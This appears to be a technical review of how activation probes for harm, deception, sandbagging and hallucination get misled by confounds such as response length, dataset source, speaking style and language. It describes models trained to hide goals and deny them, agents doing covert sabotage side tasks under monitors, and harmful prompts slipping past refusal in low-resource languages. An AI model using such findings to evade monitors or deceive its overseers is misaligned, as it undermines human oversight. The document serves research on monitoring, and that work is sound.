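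Using only the last token avoids both effects but makes the result depend on the template. One format ends with an end-of-turn marker, another with a full stop, and a multiple-choice format perhaps with a single letter. Activations at these tokens differ for reasons unrelated to harm. The last token's position also equals the length of the text, so any positional information in its activation is information about length.

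### Gemini probes on short and long prompts

Kramár and colleagues ran into the problems of the mean and the maximum with their probes for cyberattack requests. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and also chose the thresholds on short prompts. They then tested them on long prompts, made by surrounding a request with code repositories. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The results depended heavily on the pooling rule:

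| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |

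The mean missed nearly every attack amid the surrounding code. The sum of maxima caught every attack but also flagged most harmless prompts. The long harmless prompts contained coding requests from the short test set, so the rise in the share flagged, from 1.12% to 82.14%, probably came from the added code rather than a different kind of request. The code added content as well as length, and some of that content may have resembled an attack.

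Kramár and colleagues selected the rule in the last row for further tests. It uses learned weights to average the scores within each window of ten tokens, then keeps the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single stray token, while a short harmful passage can still stand out in a very long prompt. A probe with learned averaging weights also worked when trained on long prompts. It missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long harmless prompts, but training cost 22 times as much.

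### One template with opposite effects

The choice of pooling rule can reverse the apparent effect of a change in the text, as it did in an experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The experimenter trained logistic probes on 287 role-playing answers, some honest and some deceptive. The test set had 912 answers to multiple-choice questions, where the deceptive answers were sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. All the answers came from existing datasets, so Llama only processed them. The experimenter then replaced each test answer with a fixed sentence that stated only the chosen option.

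| Tokens in the average | AUROC, original answers | AUROC, fixed template |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The template raised AUROC by 0.207 when the probe used the average over the whole response, but lowered it by 0.192 when the probe used the last four tokens. The difference between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. Testing only one rule would not have shown that the effect of a uniform format depended on which tokens the probe used.

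The experimenter does not claim that format caused the reversed ranking in the first cell. The template simultaneously changed the answers' length, their wording and the position of the chosen option. It also deleted the reasoning that the deception labels were based on, so the replacement sentences may not be deceptive. Each pooling rule had its own probe, so comparing the rules changes the probe as well as the tokens.

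The result also comes from a single template and one confirmatory model. In earlier trials with whole-response averaging, the template had almost no effect on Gemma 2 9B, a model from a different family. Knowing only which dataset a question came from gave an AUROC of 0.946, and the probes may have used the same information. The experimenter later fixed a formatting error in the training answers, and the gap remained almost unchanged at 0.395.

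### Length as a predictor of errors

Most measurements of how length correlates with the outcome concern wrong answers rather than harmful ones. Many concern hallucinations, fluent statements that are false or unsupported.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared hallucination detectors on three sets of factual questions, with another model judging whether each answer was right. Wrong answers tended to be longer. Counting the tokens in an answer gave an average AUROC of 0.671 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.693 for Mistral 7B. Averaging the length of several answers to the same question raised these figures to 0.721 and 0.713. Of the five more elaborate detectors, four did better on Llama but only one did on Mistral. The paper's claim that length rivals sophisticated methods therefore holds better for Mistral than for Llama.

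Two of those detectors use activations. EigenScore measures how consistent the activations are across several answers to one question, and eRank estimates how many dimensions the activations occupy. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, and eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80. Both detectors may still measure something besides length, but correlations this high limit how much. Perplexity, which is based on the model's output probabilities, had a correlation with length of 0.84 on Llama and −0.42 on Mistral, so the direction of the bias can differ between models.

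RAGTruth is a collection of answers based on supplied documents, with hallucinations labelled by people. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) sorted the dataset's Llama 2 13B answers into five groups by length. The share with at least one hallucination rose from 0.27 in the shortest group to 0.85 in the longest. Token count alone had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any uncertainty score they tested on that model and dataset.

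Part of this rise may come from how the label is defined. An answer counts as hallucinated if any part of it is unsupported, and a longer answer has more parts. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of being unsupported, whatever the answer's length, 27% of three-sentence answers and 85% of 18-sentence answers would count as hallucinated. RAGTruth also mixes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data, so some of the rise may reflect differences between tasks. Harm labels can depend on length in the same way as hallucination labels if one harmful passage is enough to mark a whole answer as harmful.

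### When the labels depend on length too

Length can also affect the labels. Many studies of hallucination grade answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. Its usual version combines recall, the share of the reference found in the answer, with precision, the share of the answer found in the reference. Suppose the reference has 5 words and an answer of n words contains all of them in order. The score is 10 / (5 + n). A 5-word answer scores 1, but a 30-word answer scores 0.29, below a common cutoff of 0.3, so the rule labels it a hallucination even though it is correct.

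Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove how such labelling errors affect the AUROC of a score meant to express the model's uncertainty. The true AUROC, *A*, is the probability that a correct answer gets a lower score than an incorrect one. The share of answers labelled correct that really are correct is *a*, and the share of answers labelled incorrect that really are incorrect is *b*.

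The proof considers every pair of one answer labelled correct and one labelled incorrect. The true labels of such a pair can combine in four ways, and the measured AUROC is the average over the four, weighted by how often each occurs. If the labelling errors are independent of the score once the true label is known, two combinations are easy to work out. A pair with correct labels contributes A, and a pair with both labels wrong contributes 1 − A. When the two answers are really both correct or both incorrect, the score can only guess, which contributes 0.5. The weighted average simplifies to

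measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

If the true AUROC is 0.80 and a = b = 0.9, the measured AUROC is 0.74. Independent errors shrink every score's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. As long as a + b is greater than 1, better scores still rank above worse ones, apart from chance variation in small samples.

This no longer holds when the errors are correlated with the score. Suppose the labelling rule tends to mislabel answers as correct when the score is low and as incorrect when it is high. In all four combinations, the answer labelled correct is then more likely to have the lower score than it would be with independent errors, so the measured AUROC is too high. If the errors run the other way, it is too low. The size of this distortion varies between scoring methods, so a worse method can rank above a better one.

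In a hypothetical dataset, half of all answers are long, half are correct, and length is unrelated to correctness. A labelling rule is accurate on short answers but marks every long answer incorrect. All the answers labelled correct are then short, while two thirds of those labelled incorrect are long. Using length as the uncertainty score gives a measured AUROC of 2/3 + 1/6 = 0.83, although the true value is 0.5. A probe could lower its training loss on these labels by learning length.

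Santilli and colleagues found the predicted pattern in real data when they tested eight uncertainty methods with seven labelling rules. Length alone was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers. The model judges also agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers. Using a model judge does not fully solve the problem, because a judge that also helps produce the uncertainty score may make the same mistakes in both roles.

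*The Illusion of Progress* reports that, on one set of questions, eRank's AUROC for Mistral was 0.925 with ROUGE labels and 0.678 with labels from a model judge. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added length but no information, raised an AUROC based on ROUGE from 0.852 to 0.964. With a model judge, length still had some predictive value in that paper, whereas Santilli and colleagues found it the weakest method. The two studies used different prompts and models, and *The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals as hallucinations, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

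### Length under exact grading

A grader that checks only the final answer largely removes the bias in the labels. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight models on five problem sets and graded each answer by exact match. On the 500 math problems in MATH-500, output length predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929, depending on the model. This association is real, most likely because harder problems lead to longer solutions and more mistakes. The highest value came from Gemma 3 27B, which had no special training in reasoning, so such training was not the cause.

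On multiple-choice questions, where length varies less, its AUROC ranged from 0.521 to 0.798. A small part of the labelling problem remained, because the grader marked a response wrong if it could not match it to one of the options, and such responses tended to be long, especially from Gemma models. Length's AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the other four benchmarks, and for six of the eight models no other signal's AUROC fell more.

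A feature can have a meaningful name and still depend mainly on length. Althoubi found that the raw count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.815, but the count relative to length reached only 0.611.

### Evidence that length does not explain everything

To check whether length accounts for the success of uncertainty scores, Agnimo and colleagues also divided answers into five groups by length. Within these groups, token count fell close to chance, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. For Mistral 7B, two scores based on output probabilities stayed informative in all five groups, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75, so length cannot be the main source of their success on that model.

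On both Llama 2 models, however, the same two scores were near or below chance within the groups. The AUROC of a score based on attention weights rose from 0.50 among the shortest answers to 0.77 among the longest on Llama 2 13B, but showed no such trend on Mistral. Agnimo and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores have no recurring dependence on length. Their results support this only in the sense that no single pattern holds across models, and length cannot safely be ignored in any particular case.

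This check was possible on only one of the four datasets. On LongWiki, which asks for long factual answers, 99.45% of Llama 2 13B's valid answers stopped at the 256-token limit. Token count had an average AUROC of 0.49 on that dataset, as expected when nearly all the answers have the same length.

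## Formatting, wording and dataset source

Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in more than length, because researchers tend to take them from different datasets. Each dataset has its own authors, vocabulary and way of phrasing requests, so a probe can learn to recognise the dataset instead of harmfulness.

### How the source becomes the label

Harmful prompts often come from AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTails, which are used to test how models respond to dangerous requests, and harmless prompts often come from Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 everyday instructions. *INSEP* (November 2026), which proposes a defence against removing a model's ability to refuse, still used these four datasets and sampled harmful and harmless prompts independently. *INSEP* also tested harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, but its comparison of training sets favoured Alpaca.

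With this recipe, source and label coincide perfectly. Suppose harm adds a vector a of length 1 to an activation, and the style of the harmful dataset adds a vector f of length 3 at right angles to a. The two always occur together in training, so the difference of means is v = a + f. Using v · h as the score, with a threshold of 5 halfway between the two training groups, gives these results:

| Prompt | Activation | Score | Flagged? |
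|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in the harmful dataset's style | a + f | 10 | Yes |
| Harmless, in another style | 0 | 0 | No |
| Harmless, in the harmful dataset's style | f | 9 | Yes |
| Harmful, in another style | a | 1 | No |

The probe makes no mistakes on the kinds of prompt it was trained on but gets both new combinations wrong, even though the model represents harm exactly. If all four combinations were equally common in training, f would cancel out of the difference and v would equal a.

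### New datasets and harmless rewrites

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found both kinds of error in real probes. They trained support vector machines, an alternative to logistic regression, on the last token's activation in the last layer. On held-out prompts from the training datasets, accuracy was above 98%. They then kept Alpaca as the harmless training set, used either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful one, and tested the probes on datasets they had not trained on. The ranges cover seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families:

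| Harmful training set | Accuracy on the training sources | On HarmBench (all harmful) | On AdvBench (all harmful) | On Dolly (all harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 99.2–100% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 79.2–87.6% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 89.0–95.2% |

On a dataset with only harmful prompts, accuracy is the share of prompts that the probe flags. It can fall to near zero because the threshold no longer fits, even if the probe still scores harmful prompts above harmless ones. But the threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation here, because after training on ForbiddenQuestions, the probes for six of the seven models flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. The probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged 10.2% of the Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench prompts.

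Grammar may be part of the reason. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench and HarmBench, like Alpaca, consist mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to separate questions from commands would classify most AdvBench and HarmBench prompts as harmless.

In the first of three further studies, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up how strongly each word or short phrase is associated with the harmful training set. Its accuracy on the training sources was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. A classifier could therefore pass the original test using vocabulary alone, though this does not show that the probes relied on it.

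The second study used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with innocent ones while keeping the phrasing, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified 98.6% to 100% of the original prompts, but only 8% to 37% of the rewrites. Since the rewrites are harmless, a probe with 8% accuracy flagged 92% of them as harmful. The paper describes this as high accuracy in one caption, which would be right only if the correct label for the rewrites were "harmful".

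In the third study, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase the harmless rewrites and remove the original phrasing. Accuracy recovered to between 82.7% and 100%. They then tested the probes on the safe prompts in XSTest, which are innocent requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts. The team concluded that the probes had learned both the phrasing of instructions and particular trigger words.

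The paraphrasing experiment needs another comparison because Wang and colleagues report no results for paraphrased versions of the harmful prompts. If the probes also classified those as harmless, the reason might be that paraphrasing by GPT-4o makes any prompt look more like Alpaca, whose instructions came from another language model. The rewrites may also be unusual because GPT-4o was told to replace dangerous words with ones that sounded or looked similar. The example it was given changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes".

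### What these failures imply about the model

When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models classified between 96.5% and 100% of them correctly on each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The failures therefore show which shortcut the training data allowed, not that the models lack a representation of harm.

Wang and colleagues call superficial learning inherent to probing because logistic regression and a small neural network failed in similar ways. But they trained every classifier on the same kind of mismatched data, so the failures could have come from the data rather than from probing itself. Their test of different layers also points to the data, since probes reached 94% to 98% accuracy on the training sources even in the first layer, where the model has done little processing.

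Even if a model answers correctly when asked directly about harm, harm may be harder to find in its activations when it isn't asked. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that adding an instruction to classify the prompt helped probes rank examples from datasets left out of training, even when the instruction contained no words related to attacks. The paper claims only that a classification format makes the result transfer better, not that the improved probes detect true harmfulness.

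Source shortcuts may not explain every drop in performance on new data. *Prompted to Discriminate* describes earlier work by Fomin in which leaving a whole dataset out of training lowered AUROC by 8 to 16 points. Fomin identified features specific to individual datasets but found that they did not causally account for the drop.

Probes do better when alarming words appear in both classes of training data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes on XSTest, which has this property, and obtained AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. Changing the source still lowered the probes' AUROCs, to between 0.669 and 0.840 on OR-Bench, a dataset by other authors.

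### False statements without deception

Training data for deception probes often combines lying with other things, such as false statements, role-play or an instruction to deceive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether two published probes could distinguish lying from these other things. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained both probes for Llama 3.3 70B. One was trained on facts that the model completed truthfully or falsely as instructed, and the other on role-played conversations in which a character had a reason to lie. In the new tests, the model often said something false, but never to mislead the user.

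Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the responses in four of the tests: sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactual statements, and an actor reciting a scripted lie. Both flagged fewer than 36% when the model spoke as a visiting alien, or when it paraphrased or translated someone else's lie. When it spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the responses and the other probe flagged 4%.

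The probes flagged most recited lies but few translated ones, so a lie's content alone was not enough to trigger them. In the published examples, the model surrounds a translation or paraphrase with neutral comments about its work. Both probes averaged their scores over the whole response, so these comments may have diluted the signal. The low rate at which the probes flagged the alien is weaker evidence that they distinguish lies well, because the alien in the published example correctly names Russia as the largest country.

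Flagging sarcasm is a mistake if the probe is meant to detect deception, but not if it is meant to detect false statements. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes. False-alarm rates also do not show whether real lies would score higher than recited ones, which would matter when choosing a new threshold.

### Style changes and failed lies

A change in speaking style can stop a probe from detecting lies. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, had four sizes of Gemma 3 answer 1,000 factual questions, both when told to be honest and when told to answer falsely. Probes separated the two sets of answers with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's, a poet's or a robot's. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.759 for 4 billion, 0.609 for 12 billion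 and 0.485 for 27 billion. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the cues the probes had learned.

Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the probe's average AUROC on the four unseen styles, which reached 0.983 on the largest model. The earlier score of 0.485 is not a fair baseline for this result because the second experiment also used a different layer. At that layer, a probe without any style training already scored 0.921 on the same four styles, so the extra training added only 0.062. The gain on the 4-billion-parameter model was similar, from 0.916 to 0.979. Kumar attributes the original collapse entirely to narrow training data, but on the largest model the change of layer made a much bigger difference than the added styles.

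The probes may detect the instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model may not have lied, usually because it gave the correct answer despite its instructions. On the two models that Kumar checked, the probes separated these examples from honest answers as well as they separated successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. Kumar notes that the probes could also be detecting an intention to deceive, which would be useful to a monitor, but every deceptive example included an instruction to deceive, so the data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

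The probes also transferred poorly between kinds of deception. On the largest model, a probe trained on the factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 when tested on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs.

### When the text gives the behaviour away

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, bias, and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Filtering out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

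They also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models the probes had an AUROC of 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. The trained models may also represent the behaviour differently from models that follow a prompt, so the lack of textual evidence may not explain the whole gap.

Textual evidence can be useful. A monitor that detects an instruction to underperform provides useful information, although a text filter might detect the instruction too. The result is misleading when researchers present it as evidence that a probe can detect sandbagging in a model that received no such instruction.

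### False alarms from biology terms

Adding harmless text to the training data does not always stop a probe from reacting to particular words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that monitor conversations for help with biological and chemical weapons. Earlier developers had trained such probes on plenty of harmless scientific text, but isolated terms still caused false alarms. In one example, a novelist asks whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds too much like a real disease, and an existing probe flags the request.

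To test this, He and colleagues placed 64 alarming terms in innocent settings, such as crossword clues, translation requests and code comments. They kept 448 prompts that a model judge rated clearly innocent. All the probes did worse when these prompts served as the harmless examples than they did on the standard biology tests. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier also did worse, so keyword errors are not limited to probes.

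He and colleagues blame pooling rules that give most of the weight to a few high scores. Their alternative averages the scores in each window of 16 tokens and then averages the eight highest windows. During training, it also penalises uneven scores in harmless conversations. They measured the effect with log-space AUROC, a version of AUROC that focuses on false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. In the biology tests on Llama 3.1 8B, their probe scored 82%, compared with 65% for an earlier window-based probe.

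The improvement on the innocent keyword prompts was much smaller, at 1.5 points of ordinary AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3 8B. This may be because the windows overlap. A new window ends at every token, so one extreme token raises the average of up to 16 windows and can fill all eight places. The rule therefore does not guarantee that the evidence comes from separate parts of a conversation. The new probe still flagged questions about *Plague Inc.*, a video game in which the player spreads a disease.

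### Broader training data and richer probes

Some researchers now build training data that makes shortcuts less useful. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses six datasets of paired examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one dataset, the median difference is seven words. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, half of them containing a statement that the model should be able to identify as false. It also controls for length and the number of messages.

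Most of the families use a follow-up question to separate the label from the surface of the text. After an answer that is either true or false, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the label depends only on the reply:

| Earlier answer | Reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Falsehood |
| False | Yes | Falsehood |
| False | No | Honest |

If the four cases are equally common, neither the earlier answer nor the word "yes" alone predicts the label, so a probe has to combine the two.

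Hollinsworth and colleagues often use a similar question when they apply a probe. They add it to a transcript, score the activations once with a denial as the reply and once with an admission, and subtract one score from the other. If a transcript's topic or style adds the same amount to both scores, the subtraction removes that amount. Besides linear probes, they tried more complex ones, including a small transformer that combines information across tokens and across six layers.

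The researchers tested the probes on two sets of agent tasks from outside the training data, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The agents had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 at detecting steps taken after the agent had begun its side task, while the strongest monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. These catch rates may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers set the thresholds on the test data.

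The agents were instructed to do the side task, so a probe might have detected the instruction instead of the sabotage. The test partly guards against this by counting the steps before the side task began as negatives. Based on the published counts, a score that detected only the instruction would have an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.85 on SHADE-Arena for the three largest models. The best probes did much better, but a score that combined detection of the instruction with progress through the run could also exceed that range.

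Another test removes most of the wording cues a probe could use. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, so the same denial can be a lie from one version and true from another. They tested whether probes could distinguish each version's denials of its own goal from its denials of goals it did not have. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. The researchers had kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning, which may have made the task easier, although the probes had no access to that reasoning.

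Training a model to pursue a goal might change its activations whenever the goal's topic comes up, whether or not the model is lying. One of the eight versions promotes a fictional cloud company to business customers but behaves like the original model with free users, so comparing its answers to the two groups tests this possibility. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of its denials of the same goal to free users, so the topic alone did not trigger the probe.

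These results are far better than the 0.51 and 0.58 in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, but the two studies used different behaviours, models and probes. The hidden-goal tests do not show that probes are better than using the model's output probabilities. Comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny that it had lied gave a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight versions, compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe.

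The wording of the follow-up question still mattered for small models. Rewording it changed a probe's AUROC on SHADE-Arena by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. The training data is also largely artificial, and only 5.5% of it includes written reasoning.

Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the amount and variety of training data separately. AUROC kept rising up to the full training set of about 153,000 examples. But at a fixed size of 15,000 or 39,000 examples, drawing them from more families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015. This result only weakly supports the idea that variety itself made the probes work. Since 19 of the 28 families use the follow-up question, even a small selection of families may rule out the simplest shortcuts.

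## Language and output likelihood

Texts can also differ in their language and in the probability the model assigns to them, and the two often change together. Most models train on far more English than Amharic or Tajik, so an Amharic sentence usually gets a lower probability than its English translation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found internal features, each tied to one language, that influence both the language a model writes in and the probability it assigns to text. If a probe does badly on Amharic prompts, the cause may therefore be the language itself or the text's low probability.

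### Language identity in activations

The language of a text is easy to read from a model's activations. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) trained probes to identify it in six multilingual models. Accuracy was above 90% at every layer after the initial embedding, and linear probes did almost as well as small neural networks.

Other research describes the middle layers as largely shared between languages. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reviews earlier studies, most of which found language-specific features in the first and last layers and a more neutral representation, close to English, in the middle layers. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) uses this pattern by averaging a language's activations in a middle layer and in the last layer, then treating the dimensions that differ most between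 the two averages as specific to that language.

These findings are compatible, because a probe can detect a small difference if it is consistent. Suppose changing the language shifts activations by 1 along some direction, and other variation along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.2. A threshold halfway between the two languages is 2.5 standard deviations from each language's mean, so a probe is right 99% of the time. Changing the topic could still move the activations ten times as far in other directions.

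### Spanish code and English prose

One experiment tested what a classifier learns when language and another property coincide perfectly. The researchers trained classifiers on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to separate Spanish passages containing code from English prose, then tested the classifiers on Spanish prose and English code. The classifiers sorted the new passages by language rather than by whether they contained code.

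The researchers repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 properties, including formality, passive voice, harmful advice and lying. They gave each property a single strength, like a chess rating, and the difference between two strengths predicted which property a classifier would follow. For pairs left out of the calculation, the prediction was right 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuned models.

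For probes, a property's strength roughly matched how far it moved the average activation. Language was among the strongest properties, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. So if a dataset's harmful examples are mostly in one language and its harmless ones in another, a probe will probably learn to detect the language rather than harmfulness. Making the weak properties more blatant, for example by turning every sentence into an egregious lie, barely changed the probes' behaviour. Naming the intended property in the prompt helped fine-tuned models but had little effect on probes that averaged activations over the passage.

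Language was strong in the early layers and strongest in the late ones, but much weaker in the middle, which fits the earlier studies. Harmfulness was also relatively stronger in a model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers designed the experiments and wrote the report themselves, and used AI agents mainly to run the experiments. Because they had not coded many of the experiments themselves, they thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, though they were fairly confident in the overall pattern.

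### Refusal rates by language

Language is also linked to the outcome, because models refuse harmful requests much less often in some languages than in others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful prompts into 13 languages and measured how often three models complied:

| Model | English | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
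| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested three more languages on a larger Qwen2.5 model. The model complied with 4.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Averaged over three models, the refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in the most common languages to 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the least common. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the least common languages, so they retained some ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

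When refusal rates differ this much between languages, a language detector can be mistaken for a refusal predictor. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of harmful prompts from the most and least common language groups, and each prompt is scored 1 if its language is common and 0 if it is not. At the refusal rates Aziz and colleagues found, 67% of the refused prompts and 18% of the answered ones would be in common languages. The score would then predict refusal with an AUROC of 0.74, although it uses only the prompt's language.

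### Whether refusal and harm directions transfer

A direction computed in one language often works in others. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the refusal direction from English prompts also controlled refusal in the other languages they tested, and that directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about equally well. The directions were roughly parallel, but in many languages the activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped more than in English.

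Ivanova found that the universality of refusal directions across languages has limits. The direction extracted from Belarusian prompts worked almost as well as the English one, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions had little or no effect on refusal, even in those languages. A refusal direction comes from the contrast between prompts the model tends to refuse and prompts it tends to answer, so if the model answers nearly everything in a language, the contrast may contain hardly any refusal.

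A model might represent a request as harmful and still comply, so its representation of harm has to be measured separately from refusal. Aziz and colleagues computed a harm direction from the ten most common languages and used it to score prompts in the others. Its AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including many in which the models rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower in the least common languages.

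A shift like this can make a threshold fail without changing the AUROC. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts score 10 and 4 in English, but 5 and 1 in Swahili. The ranking is perfect within each language, but a threshold of 7 catches every harmful prompt in English and none in Swahili. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to choose a better threshold.

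The high AUROC may itself be misleading. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same collections as Wang, Wang and colleagues, with harmful prompts from sources such as AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, so a probe might still be recognising the source. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this by training probes in English and applying them to nine other languages. One set of probes contrasted AdvBench with Alpaca. The other used XSTest, in which the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones. These are some of the AUROCs on Qwen2.5 7B:

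| Language | AdvBench and Alpaca | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The results on Aya Expanse, a model designed for many languages, were similar. To check whether poor translation contributed to the drop, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. It might explain part of the drop, since Amharic had both the worst translations and the largest drop. But Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same translation score, and the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

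Text length could also contribute to the drops in AUROC. Qwen's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, used 1.07 tokens per English word for the Mandarin translations and 8.19 for the Telugu ones. After Balani and Panda accounted for tokens per word and translation quality, the link between how common a language is and the size of its drop was no longer statistically significant. With only nine languages, they could not separate the two explanations. Hindi also needed more than five tokens per word, yet its AUROC fell by only 0.069.

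Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in less common languages. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the two columns come from different probes at different layers (on Qwen, layer 13 of 28 for the first and layer 23 for the second). Late layers contain more language-specific information, so a probe there might transfer badly even if the middle layers represent harm well in every language. The paper also describes XSTest's 200 harmful prompts as safe requests, probably by mistake, since XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe counterparts. The results still show that a near-perfect AUROC on AdvBench and Alpaca is little evidence of how well a probe will perform on harder prompts in Telugu or Amharic.

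Detectors of factual errors have a similar problem with transfer. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models made many more mistakes in the less common languages, but detectors trained and tested in the same language lost much less accuracy than the models did. The activations therefore contained useful information about errors in each language. Detectors trained only in English did poorly in the other languages, though adding examples from the target language reduced the gap.

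### Mean log-probability per token

The usual measure of output likelihood is the mean log-probability per token. For a text of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, it is

ℓ = (1/T) × Σ log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1})

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If a three-token text has probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, then ℓ is −0.92 with natural logarithms. Perplexity is exp(−ℓ), here 2.5, so a less likely text has a higher perplexity.

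Activations contain much of the information about likelihood (ℓ). In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear regressions to predict ℓ from the activations of six models, with R² between 0.51 and 0.73. As with language, a probe could therefore detect likelihood instead of the intended property whenever likelihood is associated with the label.

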